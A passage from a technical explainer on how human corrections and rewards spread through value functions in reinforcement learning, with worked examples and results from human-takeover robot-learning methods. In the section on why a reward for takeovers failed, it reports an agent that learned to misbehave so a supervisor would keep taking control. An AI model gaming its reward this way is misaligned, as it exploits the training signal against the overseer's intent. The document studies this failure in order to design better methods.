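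With replay, the software saves each transition and later updates from it again without moving the robot. The order of these updates strongly affects how far a reward spreads. *Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks* (2017) points out that, without traces, the learner has to sample the right stored step before a reward can move back another place. After one pass along the corridor, replaying the steps from s1 to s5 has the same effect as a second pass and gets no further than s3. Replaying them from s5 back to s1 gives −0.75, −0.338, −0.152 and −0.068 at s4, s3, s2 and s1, so a single sweep reaches the start.

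Prioritized sweeping automates this by working backwards from the states with the largest TD errors. Right after a correction, it updates the ramp first, then the states that lead to it. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) also uses the successor representation to account for how relevant each stored experience is. This significantly improved performance in a maze and in Atari games.

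A correction spreads fastest if the software has already learned M. Blier and colleagues note that a new reward then updates the whole value function at once. Here, the software multiplies the column for s4 by −1 to get all the final changes. The advantage comes from trips the robot made before the correction. A table that starts from nothing has no such advantage, since learning M by TD and multiplying by the rewards is equivalent to learning V by TD.

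When values are stored in a table and the policy is fixed, the choice between these methods affects how fast the values converge but not what they converge to. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) notes that the true value function, which satisfies the one-step Bellman equation, is also the only solution to the k-step equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the corresponding point for every λ. Convergence requires the learner to keep visiting every state and, where outcomes are random, to reduce its learning rate over time. Shared parameters remove this guarantee. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) shows that TD and Monte Carlo can settle on different values when the approximator cannot represent the true ones. In neural networks, λ also affects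 how updates spread between neighbouring states.

### When the robot can go round

So far the robot has had no choice but to drive over the ramp. Suppose that at s3 it can take a detour that costs 0.2 and rejoins the route at s5. Before the correction, driving straight on was worth 0 and the detour −0.2, so the robot went straight. Afterwards, straight on is worth −0.9 and the detour is still worth −0.2. The robot takes the detour, and the final changes are much smaller:

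| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way round | −0.729 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Detour costing 0.2 | −0.162 | −0.18 | −0.2 | −1 |

The ramp is as bad as before, but s1 is only slightly worse, because a robot at s1 would now take the detour. When an agent can avoid the corrected state, the values of earlier states should change less. If the detour were as good as the original route was before the correction, the values of s1 to s3 should not change at all, however strongly the supervisor objected.

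The upstream change also has a ceiling. If the penalty is below about 0.22, going straight remains the better choice and the correction spreads back in full. Above that, the value of s1 falls by 0.162 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Someone who makes a correction ten times larger to stress it will therefore see no further effect at the start of the route, and could easily mistake this for undergeneralization.

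How much of this saving a learner gets depends on its bootstrap target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that Q-learning uses the best next action, SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, and Expected SARSA averages over the actions its policy might take. Suppose the robot takes the worse option at s3 one time in ten to explore. Q-learning still lowers s3 by 0.2, while Expected SARSA lowers it by 0.25 because this robot will sometimes drive over the ramp. Both figures are correct, but Q-learning's applies to a robot that has stopped exploring.

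Avoiding the ramp also stops the robot from learning more about it. With one-step Q-learning and a learning rate of 0.5, the value of going straight at s3 falls to −0.225 on the second pass. If the table already has the right value for the detour, the robot takes the detour from the third pass on and stops visiting the ramp, whose value stays at −0.75. The unfinished estimate does no harm while the detour is open. But if the supervisor later has the ramp resurfaced and withdraws her objection, a robot that never explores will not learn that the ramp is now acceptable.

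### Changing a reward, a value or an action

Software can also store a correction as a value. Suppose an engineer lowers the value of s4 by 1 and holds it there, while ordinary TD learning continues everywhere else. In the original corridor, this gives the same changes at s1, s2 and s3 as the lower reward did. The results differ once the robot can return to s4. If the route is a loop, with s5 leading back to s1, the final changes are:

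| Correction at s4 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lower by 1 on every visit | −1.780 | −1.978 | −2.198 | −2.442 | −1.602 |
| Value held 1 lower | −0.729 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 | −0.656 |

The lower reward counts again on every lap. The fixed value already stands for everything that happens from s4 onwards, so only the first arrival matters. If T is the number of steps until the robot first reaches s\*, the change at s is

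ΔV(s) = E[γᵀ] × ΔV(s\*), where E[γᵀ] = M(s, s\*) / M(s\*, s\*)

*Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) draws the same distinction between the successor representation, which counts all future visits, and a first-occupancy representation, which suits tasks where the agent should reach a state quickly rather than often. The ratio also appears in *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024), which uses its logarithm to measure how far one state is from another in time. This distance depends on direction, so in the corridor the distance from s3 to s4 is short, but the distance from s5 to s4 is infinite.

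If the engineer lowers the value of s4 once and doesn't hold it there, the next pass moves s3 to −0.45 but also moves s4 halfway back to 0, because the lower value doesn't match the rewards. A pass later, s2 falls and s4 moves closer to 0, and eventually every value returns to where it started. A person's correction to a state's value, and its effect on earlier states, therefore last only if the learner's own updates can't overwrite the correction.

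A supervisor who steers the robot into the detour corrects its action, and this has the opposite effect on earlier values. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used to compare policies, gives the size of the effect. In the scaling used by Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, the gain from replacing an old policy with a new one equals the sum of the old policy's advantages for the new policy's actions, over the states that the new policy visits. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. If the policies differ at s\* alone, every other state drops out of the sum:

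V_new(s) − V_old(s) = M_new(s, s\*) × A_old(s\*, a_new)

M_new counts visits under the new policy, and a_new is the corrected action. With the −1 at s4 in place, a robot that always drives straight on has a value of −0.9 at s3. The detour is worth −0.2, so its advantage is +0.7. Once the robot adopts the detour, s3 gains 0.7, s2 gains 0.63 and s1 gains 0.567, while s4 and s5 stay the same. The gain at s1 matches the rise in its value from −0.729 to −0.162.

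A takeover shows that the ramp was worse than the robot estimated, which lowers the value of every state before it, and that there was a better action at s3, which raises those values again. Software that records a penalty for the takeover but doesn't learn the better action will undervalue the start of the route.

### When spreading backwards is right

A correction should spread backwards when the earlier action causes the fault. If the outdoor route has no exit before the ramp, the mistake was leaving the covered walkway, and the robot can learn this only if the turn off the walkway loses value.

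When an earlier state's value falls, the robot's behaviour there changes only if the available actions differ in how likely they are to lead to the ramp. Suppose the robot switched on its headlights at s2. It would have reached the ramp with or without them, so both actions lose the same value and the choice between them stays the same. But this holds only if the learner has experience of both actions. If the robot has only ever driven with its headlights on, the value of that action falls in the table while the value of driving without them stays the same, and the robot may start to avoid using its headlights.

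All of this depends on M, which describes one policy. Murphy stresses that the successor representation gives values for any new reward function without further learning, but this works only while the policy is fixed, and a correction is usually meant to change the policy. If the software multiplies the −1 by the old matrix, the value of s1 falls by 0.729, but the correct drop for a robot that takes the detour is 0.162. If s1 also offers a lift with a penalty of 0.3, the correction overgeneralizes in time, and the robot takes the lift and gives up the whole corridor, even though the corridor with its detour is still the better route.

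Traces can cause the same mistake, because they carry back the result of the route the robot has just driven. With λ = 1, the first pass after the correction lowers the value of s1 by 0.365, already more than the right amount. A robot that always picks the higher value then switches to the lift and never returns to learn that the detour solves the problem. One-step Q-learning is slower but avoids this mistake in this example. Its target for s2 uses the better action at s3, which is never worth less than −0.2, so the value of s1 never falls below −0.162.

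Old logs raise a similar problem. A multi-step return from a trip before the correction includes the drive over the ramp, even if the robot would now turn off before reaching it. *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016) adjusts such returns for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy the agent is learning about. This makes the correct values the fixed point of the updates again, but for learning the best policy, convergence is proved only for some choices of λ. Kakade and Langford's algorithm instead limits the mismatch by mixing only a fraction of the new policy into the old one at each update, which keeps the states the agent visits close to those in its data.

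Some agents also update their values from simulated experience, and an error in the simulation can then send a correction to the wrong place or block it. In *Dyna*, the best-known design of this kind, the agent learns a model of how actions change the state and uses its predictions as additional experience. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the model predicts states that the agent can never reach. The values of those states can be arbitrary because real experience never updates them, yet the agent uses them as targets for real states. If the delivery robot's model wrongly places it on a dry path beside the ramp, the value of s3 moves towards that path's value, and the correction at s4 doesn't reach s3.

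Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this by simulating backwards. Their method starts from a state the agent has visited, predicts what could have come before it, and bootstraps only from the visited state. Unlike the earlier versions of Dyna, it did not fail with an imperfect model in a test environment built to expose the problem. The same pattern appeared in three standard benchmarks.

A backward model can still predict the wrong predecessor, and the correction then lowers the value of a state that never leads to the ramp. The model's predictions also depend on the policy. If two paths lead to the ramp and the robot usually takes the first, the model will mostly predict states on that path, even after the robot's policy changes. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's data under a fixed policy, but a robot that learns from corrections as it works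 doesn't have a fixed policy.

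## Human takeovers in robot learning

A supervisor who takes over the controls rejects the robot's intended action and shows it a different one. She doesn't give a score, and because she stopped the robot, nobody finds out where its own action would have led. If the robot learns by bootstrapping, an engineer has to decide how the takeover should change a value and which other values should change with it. Spreading changes too little or too far has caused problems in experiments. Corrections applied only where the person made them teach the robot little about the rest of the task, while rewards that spread freely can raise the value of the mistakes she stepped in to fix.

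### Labelling the two actions

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, developed a method that needs no reward function. A person watches the agent and holds down a button to take control. Training then works as follows:

1. The software stores each step the agent drives as a state, an action and the next state. While the person is in control, it also stores the action the agent would have chosen.
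2. In the states where the person was in control, it moves the value of her action a_h towards +1 and the value of the agent's rejected action a_n towards −1.
3. On all stored steps, corrected or not, it applies TD learning with the reward left out.
4. It adjusts the policy towards the actions with the highest values.

The second and third steps each minimize a squared error:

label loss = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

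TD loss = (Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

Half of every training batch comes from steps the person controlled, because these become rare as the agent improves. Without this balance, a car sometimes failed to learn to pull away at the start, even after the person had demonstrated this several times.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches s3 and heads for the ramp, and the supervisor steers it into the detour. In a tabular value function, the value of the ramp at s3 moves towards −1 and the value of the detour towards +1. If both settle there and γ is 0.9, the target for the step from s2 to s3 is 0.9, because it uses the better action at s3, and the target for the step before that is 0.81. Only the +1 spreads to earlier steps. This is reasonable once the robot has learned the detour, because s3 is then a good state to be in.

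It would also make the robot prefer the route past s3 to one that never needed correcting. A route where nobody ever took over has no reward and no label, so its values in a table stay at 0. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first episode or two themselves, which puts +1 labels on ordinary driving as well and should reduce the problem.

They tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, on 50 scenes that were not used for training:

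| Method | Learns from | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Programmed reward | 1,000,000 | 0.82 |
| TD3 | Programmed reward | 1,000,000 | 0.70 |
| HG-DAgger | Imitating the person | 51,000 | 0.045 |
| IWR | Imitation, with more weight on takeovers | 45,000 | 0.465 |
| HACO | An earlier shared-control method | 40,000 | 0.139 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Labels and TD learning | 40,000 | 0.857 |
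| The same without TD learning | Labels only | 40,500 | 0.220 |

TD3 crashed about 1,740 times during training, compared with 77 times under human supervision. In CARLA, a simulated town, Proxy Value Propagation reached a success rate of 0.73 after 24,000 steps. The best competing method with a human trainer, IWR, reached 0.60, and two reward-based learners never completed a route in a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes in total. In MiniGrid Two Room, a grid-world task, the agent had to find and open a door before it could reach the goal. Proxy Value Propagation solved this task, but DQN, the ordinary value learner it was built on, failed.

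Peng and colleagues repeated the experiments with human trainers fewer times than the others and reported the best checkpoint of each run, so small differences mean little. The drop from 0.857 to 0.220 without TD learning is too large to dismiss and shows that the labels alone were not enough. But TD learning both carries labels back in time and trains the network on steps the agent drove by itself. When Peng and colleagues kept TD learning in CARLA but discarded the agent's own steps, success fell from 0.73 to 0.33. The agent's own steps were clearly important, but neither test measures how far back a single label spread.

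### Why a reward for takeovers failed

TD learning can use a reward of +1 for each human action but not a reward of −1 for each rejected one, though using both would seem simpler. A TD update requires the reward and next state from a step that actually happened. The robot never took the rejected action, so no state followed it.

In a preliminary experiment with this reward, Peng and colleagues found that the agent learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. It kept misbehaving so that the person would always take control. Suppose swerving at s2 makes the supervisor drive for the next three steps. At γ = 0.9, the discounted reward from those steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the swerve has a value of 0.9 × 2.71, or about 2.44, while driving properly has a value of 0.

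The robot can't earn this reward by copying the supervisor, because only the steps she drives count. Proxy Value Propagation attaches the +1 label to taking the detour at s3, whoever takes it, so the robot gets the high value by driving well. Both designs use +1 and the same bootstrapping, but the reward spreads back to the action that provoked the takeover, while the label spreads back to the path leading to a good choice.

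### Fitting a correction, then propagating it

Labels of +1 and −1 fix the scale of the values, which causes problems when the robot also has an ordinary reward. If a task gives a reward of 10 for a delivery, a value of +1 for the right action could be far too low. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents ICoPro, a method that avoids this by correcting the order of the actions and leaving their absolute values free. ICoPro combines corrections with a proxy reward, a programmed reward that only roughly describes the task.

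In ICoPro, a person reviews short recorded segments, so she doesn't have to take over during the drive. She may pick a state and name a better action, a_L. ICoPro then trains the value network in two phases.

In the finetune phase, it uses only the corrected states and minimizes a margin loss:

margin loss = max[Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_L)

The maximum is over all actions. The margin m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and a fixed positive number for every other action. The loss reaches zero when the corrected action's value exceeds every other action's value by at least the margin. The phase ends once the network picks the person's action in a preset fraction of the corrected states.

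In the propagation phase, ICoPro applies TD learning with the proxy reward to all recorded steps, using both one-step and n-step targets. The targets initially come from the finetuned network, so the changed values at corrected states affect the values of earlier states. The margin loss continues during this phase, which keeps TD updates from overwriting the corrections. ICoPro also applies the margin loss to states nobody labelled, using the action with the highest value under the current target network as the label. This stabilizes training and reduces human effort, but it could also reinforce a correction that the network has extended to the wrong states.

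For most tests, Jiang and colleagues used previously trained programs to label at most 1% of the steps. With the larger of two label budgets in the Atari game Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.5, close to the labeller's 66.1. A learner with only the proxy reward scored 2.0, and one that skipped the propagation phase scored 25.0. In Seaquest, ICoPro scored 1,275, above its labeller's 1,072. Skipping the propagation phase made much less difference in Ms. Pac-Man, where scores were 3,188 with it and 3,052 without it. Skipping the phase also removes the proxy reward, so these differences include the benefits of both the reward and spreading the corrections.

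Versions that used fixed labels of +1 and −1 did much worse, scoring 7.8 in Boxing without the proxy reward and 13.4 with it. This is weak evidence against Proxy Value Propagation in its original setting, where people controlled 37% of the steps in the MetaDrive test and the lack of a takeover was a sign of approval.

ICoPro also worked with poor labellers. When Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the corrective actions with random ones, performance held up as long as fewer than about a quarter were random. When half were random, ICoPro did significantly better than the labeller. It also overcame weaker labellers' faults in most of the Atari tests. In a small study with real people, 500 corrections and a reward that only penalized crashes produced a fast highway driving policy that crashed in 22% of episodes. A policy trained to imitate the same corrections crashed in 41% and was slightly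 slower.

### When a rescue rewards the mistake

Most real robots are trained with a reward for finishing the task, and with this kind of reward the spread of value can cause the opposite problem. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual baseline, HIL-SERL, which trains robot arms directly on physical tasks. A classifier uses camera images to assign a positive reward on success and 0 otherwise. A person can take over with a 3D mouse at any time. The software stores the person's movements as additional experience and trains on them with ordinary TD learning, without marking the rejected action as bad.

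This works well with enough practice. In one to two and a half hours of training per task, robots learned to assemble a timing belt, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, with near-perfect success on most tasks. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times faster.

Suppose a delivery robot takes a wrong turn, a supervisor takes over, and the parcel arrives 50 steps after the turn. With γ = 0.98, the wrong turn can receive 36% of the final reward. Some of this credit may be deserved. If the robot has learned how to recover, the turn only causes a delay, and discounting already values the turn below the direct route. If it hasn't, the turn usually leads to failure when nobody is there to help, but this can't be seen in the log of the successful delivery.

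The TD target should distinguish these cases, because it uses the value of what the robot itself would do next. But the robot never carried out its own action at the moment of the takeover, so the network has to estimate that action's value from similar ones, including the person's successful action. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads back to the wrong turn.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tried to stop this with a method called PACT. It changes HIL-SERL's training in successful episodes that contain a takeover:

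1. **Find the bad segment.** A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed, from 0 to 1. PACT looks for a drop of more than 0.045 within four steps before the takeover. The segment runs from there until progress rises three times in a row or, if it never does, until the step before the takeover.
2. **Measure the value gap.** At the takeover, PACT compares the critic's value for the robot's action with its value for the person's action. If the robot's action has the higher value, the difference is the gap. If the person's action already ranks higher, the gap is 0.
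3. **Lower the targets.** PACT subtracts a share of the gap from each TD target in the segment. The share rises from 5% at the start to 22% halfway through and 100% at the end.

With a gap of 0.2, the targets at those points fall by 0.01, 0.045 and 0.2. Liu and colleagues chose the rising weight because the early steps may have been harmless exploration. PACT also changes the policy directly, pulling it towards the person's action and pushing it away from the rejected one.

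Subtracting an amount from a TD target has the same effect as lowering the reward for that step. The correction can therefore spread to steps before the flagged segment, as long as the robot would still go on to make the same mistake.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL | Intervention rate, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85.0% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
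| Insert a block | 73.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67.0% | 95.0% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pick and place | 55.0% | 70.0% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Move a part between pegs | 10.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

The intervention rate is the share of steps that the person controlled during training. Average training time also fell, from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The hardest task accounts for much of the improvement, but PACT still scores higher on the other four tasks, 87.5% to 70%.

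Liu and colleagues tested the parts of PACT only on block insertion. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the direct change to the policy. Removing the policy change had a larger effect on the intervention rate, which rose from 32.5% to 45.0%. The critic correction seems to have improved success the most on this task. The test removed segment finding and value correction together, so it doesn't show whether the rising weight was better than an equal penalty throughout or a fixed window before the takeover.

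Liu and colleagues also compared the critic's values in the flagged segments with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's values were too high on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. PACT's were too low on all five, by 0.042 to 0.152, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four. PACT didn't necessarily overcorrect, because the returns came from episodes in which a person had rescued the robot. The same mistakes might have led to lower returns without help, but nobody measured this.

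The method also depends on finding the right segment. Movement in the flagged segments did look worse, pointing 64° to 83° away from the nearest demonstration, compared with 39° to 55° for normal movement. But the progress network assumes that a good attempt moves steadily towards completion, so PACT could penalize necessary steps if a task requires the robot to back up or repeat a motion.

### Other ways to contain the credit

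*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a correction spreads by separating a bad action from a bad state. The method learns a reference action for each state from successful human experience and stores the value of that action separately from the advantage of every other action over it. A takeover reduces the advantages of up to ten robot actions just before it, or about one second of movement, and leaves the reference value unchanged. The TD target uses the better of the robot's current action and the reference action, so the state keeps its value and the penalty does not pass to earlier steps. This matches the corridor with a detour, where the robot could avoid the ramp, so there was little reason to lower the value of the path leading to it.

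The person can also mark a state as unrecoverable. The software then gives that state the value of continued failure, and TD learning carries the value back to the actions that led there. The person therefore has separate signals for a wrong action and for a state the robot should never have reached. On five physical tasks, robots trained with ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about which steps receive an outcome label. Its method trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. If an episode contains a takeover, only the robot's steps after the last one receive the label "success" or "failure". The robot's earlier steps get no outcome label because they led to a state that needed correcting. The person's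 steps get none either, but the robot imitates them.

The software uses these labels to learn the probability that the robot will succeed from a given state. A second estimate, learned only from successful behaviour, predicts how many steps remain and, unlike the first, uses bootstrapping. Each action's weight in training depends on how much it improves the two estimates, with the emphasis shifting from the probability of success to speed as success becomes more likely.

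On three two-armed tasks, such as putting a marker into a pouch and zipping it up, the original models succeeded 36%, 44% and 12% of the time. After the first stage of training, the rates were 60%, 78% and 22%, and the best later checkpoints reached 92%, 88% and 38%. Fang and colleagues did not test the labelling rule separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

Leaving steps unlabelled prevents a rescue from counting as the robot's success, but it also removes evidence that the robot was failing. In their data collection, the operator took over in about half of the failing attempts and completed the task, which left no later robot behaviour to label. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts would fail without help and the operator rescues 25 of them. The labelled data then contain 50 successes and 25 failures, a success rate of 67%, although the robot alone would succeed in only 50% of attempts.

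The company Physical Intelligence keeps the whole episode and relies on changes in value to identify mistakes. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model trained with a method called RECAP. Its value function predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. It learns from the full return of each episode, without bootstrapping or discounting, so the outcome directly affects the training target at every step, including mistakes before a rescue.

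The software turns this value into a text label for the policy. For each action, it checks whether the predicted remaining time falls by more than a threshold over the next few steps. During training, it adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if so and "Advantage: negative" if not. When the robot is working, the policy gets the positive label. A wrong turn that adds 20 steps to the predicted time gets a negative label even if the episode ends well, unless the rescue happens within those few steps. The software always labels human corrections as positive.

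Practising on the robot with RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks the model completed successfully per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry. Failure rates fell by about half. The experiments do not show how much of this came from corrections, and some of the improvements did not need them. In one test, the model practised folding a shirt with the collar facing up, without any takeovers, and succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds. Amin and colleagues regard corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have tried, but they do not expect takeovers to improve finer details such as speed.

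### How far takeovers can be trusted

Several of these methods assume that the person's action was better than the robot's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely. They supervised a simulated arm on three tasks and produced about 40,000 steps of human control. The researchers judged those steps with separate value functions, which they trained until the arm had learned the tasks.

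By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The actions people took during takeovers implied that the task would take 3.16 times as long as with the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in their full demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended up farther from completing the task than it was when the person stepped in.

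These figures depend on a learned value function, which may undervalue good solutions the trained arm rarely used, such as grasping an object from the other side. The participants also controlled the arm through a simplified interface. Even so, the results are a problem for any method that treats every takeover as a correct ranking of two actions. If a ranking is wrong, bootstrapping or a shared network can spread the error to states where nobody intervened.

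The timing of takeovers was also a poor guide to which action was at fault. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action at the moment of a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. Takeovers differed in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Labeling the last action −1 may therefore penalize whatever the robot happened to be doing when the person lost patience. This supports methods such as PACT that look for a bad stretch of actions, but it doesn't show that PACT finds the right one.

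Recent progress was still a weak predictor of when people would step in. On held-out data, a model based on recent progress identified 61% of human-controlled steps, but only 17.5% of its positive predictions were correct. A model based on the quality of the current action identified 45% of those steps, and 11.4% of its positive predictions were correct.

### Blocking one route and leaving the other

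Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that takeovers should guide exploration without serving as correct answers. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for steps under human control. This is close to the reward that taught Peng and colleagues' agent to misbehave, so Q-OIL uses two critics to contain it. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, which trains the policy, uses this target:

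task reward + bonus + γ × (task critic's value of the next state)

The bonus raises the value of the person's action, but no other state's target includes the bonus. As the person intervenes less often, steps with the bonus make up a smaller share of the training data and have less influence.

In a small experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with a fallible program stepping in to help. When a single critic learned from both the reward and the bonus, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, so the values no longer pointed towards the goal and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal and the agent reached it. In simulated robot tasks, a single critic also did worse as the bonus grew, while performance with two critics stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

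On a physical two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. A method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning without the bonus never completed the task. People also controlled fewer of the training steps with Q-OIL, 18% instead of 25%.

Q-OIL blocks a human signal from spreading back in time, whereas Proxy Value Propagation failed without TD learning. This is probably because Q-OIL also has a task reward that can spread to earlier states, so the human signal doesn't need to. In Proxy Value Propagation, the human labels are the only information about the task, and if they didn't spread, the robot would learn almost nothing about the states between the labeled ones.

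Of these studies, the grid comes closest to measuring how far a correction spreads, because it shows the values of states where nobody intervened. The robot experiments mostly report success rates and how often people had to help. A higher success rate could mean that a correction spread to the right earlier steps, that the network applied it to similar situations, or that the policy copied the person more closely. PACT changes both the critic and the policy, and Q-OIL also trains its policy to imitate corrections, so their overall results combine these effects.

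Using two critics stops the bonus from spreading through time, but Teegavarapu and colleagues note that the network still spreads it to steps that resemble the corrected ones. If a person takes over at one wet ramp, the robot may raise the value of that person's steering movement at every ramp it represents in a similar way, including ramps where the movement would take the robot off the edge.

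## Spread to similar states through shared parameters

When a supervisor corrects a robot at one ramp, the values of ramps she has never seen can also change, because the same parameters produce every value. A short derivation gives the change in each value after a single update.

### The gradient kernel

Suppose the software makes one update at the corrected state s\*. With learning rate η and TD error δ, the parameters change by

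Δw = ηδ∇V(s\*)

If this change is small, the value of any state s changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with Δw:

ΔV(s) ≈ ∇V(s)ᵀΔw = ηδk(s, s\*), where k(s, s\*) = ∇V(s)ᵀ∇V(s\*)

The function k is the gradient kernel, also known as the neural tangent kernel. It multiplies each parameter's effect on one value by its effect on the other, and adds up the products. The kernel is large when the same parameters move both values in the same direction. It is 0 when no parameter affects both values or when the products cancel out, and negative when the parameters mostly move the two values in opposite directions.

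In a linear model, V(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a list of features describing the state. The gradient is then φ(s), and the approximation is exact. Suppose the wet ramp has features (1, 0), η is 0.5 and the correction produces a TD error of −1. The ramp's value falls by 0.5. A loading slope with features (0.8, 0.6) has a kernel of 0.8 with the ramp, so its value falls by 0.4. A lobby with features (0, 1) has a kernel of 0 and keeps its value. A state with features (−0.6, 0.8) has a kernel of −0.6, so its value would rise by 0.3 even though it received no positive feedback.

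The kernel is symmetric, so an update at the slope would change the ramp's value by the same 0.4. Spread through time only runs back to the states that lead to the corrected one, so in the five-square corridor a correction at s4 reached s3 but not s5. With shared parameters, that correction can also lower the value of s5.

The designer's choice of features fixes the kernel of a linear model. The same is true of the infinitely wide networks that theorists use to approximate real ones. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, show that the kernel of such a Q-network stays constant throughout training, even as the training batches change. For inputs of equal length, it depends only on the angle between them. Applying their kernel formula to the ramp, the slope and the lobby gives these changes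 after the same correction:

| State | Linear model | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ramp (corrected) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loading slope | −0.4 | −0.366 | −0.339 |
| Lobby | 0 | −0.080 | −0.114 |

The lobby shares no features with the ramp, but its value still falls, and it falls further in the deeper network. The value of the slope, which resembles the ramp, falls slightly less in the deeper network. Depth makes the correction spread more evenly across similar and dissimilar states.

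St-Arnaud and colleagues also derive a formula for how the values change from batch to batch while the TD targets stay fixed. The order and choice of batches strongly affect the final values, even though the kernel never changes. How much of a correction remains therefore depends partly on what the robot trains on next.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change as they learn. Lyle and colleagues add that many optimizers use momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each update, so the actual change can differ from the kernel's prediction.

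### Both routes at once

After the first update, further training on the slope may raise its value again. Bootstrapping also passes the changes at the ramp and the slope back to the states that lead to them. For a linear model and a fixed policy, one formula gives the final values.

Let Φ be a matrix with one row of features for each state. Let d(s) be the share of training updates that take place at state s, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these shares. P contains the probabilities of moving between states, as before. The average TD update to the weights is proportional to

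ΦᵀD(r + γPΦw − Φw) = ΦᵀDr − Aw, where A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ

Learning settles where this is zero, at w = A⁻¹ΦᵀDr. If a correction changes the reward at s\* by Δr, the final change in value at any state s is

ΔV(s) = φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φ(s\*)d(s\*)Δr

The factor d(s\*)Δr is the penalty scaled by how often the robot trains on the corrected state, and φ(s\*) determines which weights the penalty affects. A⁻¹ accounts for everything else those weights have to fit, including the link between each state's value and the next state's. Finally, φ(s) converts the new weights into a value at s.

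In a table, every state has its own feature, so Φ is the identity matrix. The formula then reduces to the successor matrix times Δr because d(s\*) cancels out, which generally doesn't happen when states share features.

Suppose one path leads to a wet ramp and another to a dry ramp, and every trip ends after the ramp. The software stores a separate value for each path but only one value for both ramps. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the wet ramp now has a permanent penalty of −1. The final changes depend on how often the robot uses the wet ramp:

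| State | Separate values | Shared ramp value, half of trips use the wet ramp | Shared ramp value, one trip in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ramp | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Path to the wet ramp | −0.9 | −0.45 | −0.09 |
| Dry ramp | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Path to the dry ramp | 0 | −0.45 | −0.09 |

The shared value settles at the average penalty over all ramp visits. When one trip in ten uses the wet ramp, the correction there is a tenth as strong as it should be, and it also lowers the value of the dry ramp and the path to it. A tenfold penalty would lower the wet ramp's value by the full 1, but it would lower the dry ramp's value by 1 too. Only a feature that distinguishes wet from dry would fix both errors.

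Linear TD converges when d(s) matches how often the policy visits each state. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) discusses a 1997 bound, under which the TD solution's error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow. This factor is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99.

### Corrections that grow without limit

If the training data do not match the policy, the values may never settle. Suppose s leads to s′ and a single weight w determines both values, with a feature of 1 at s and 2 at s′. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, an update at s has the following effect:

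δ = 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

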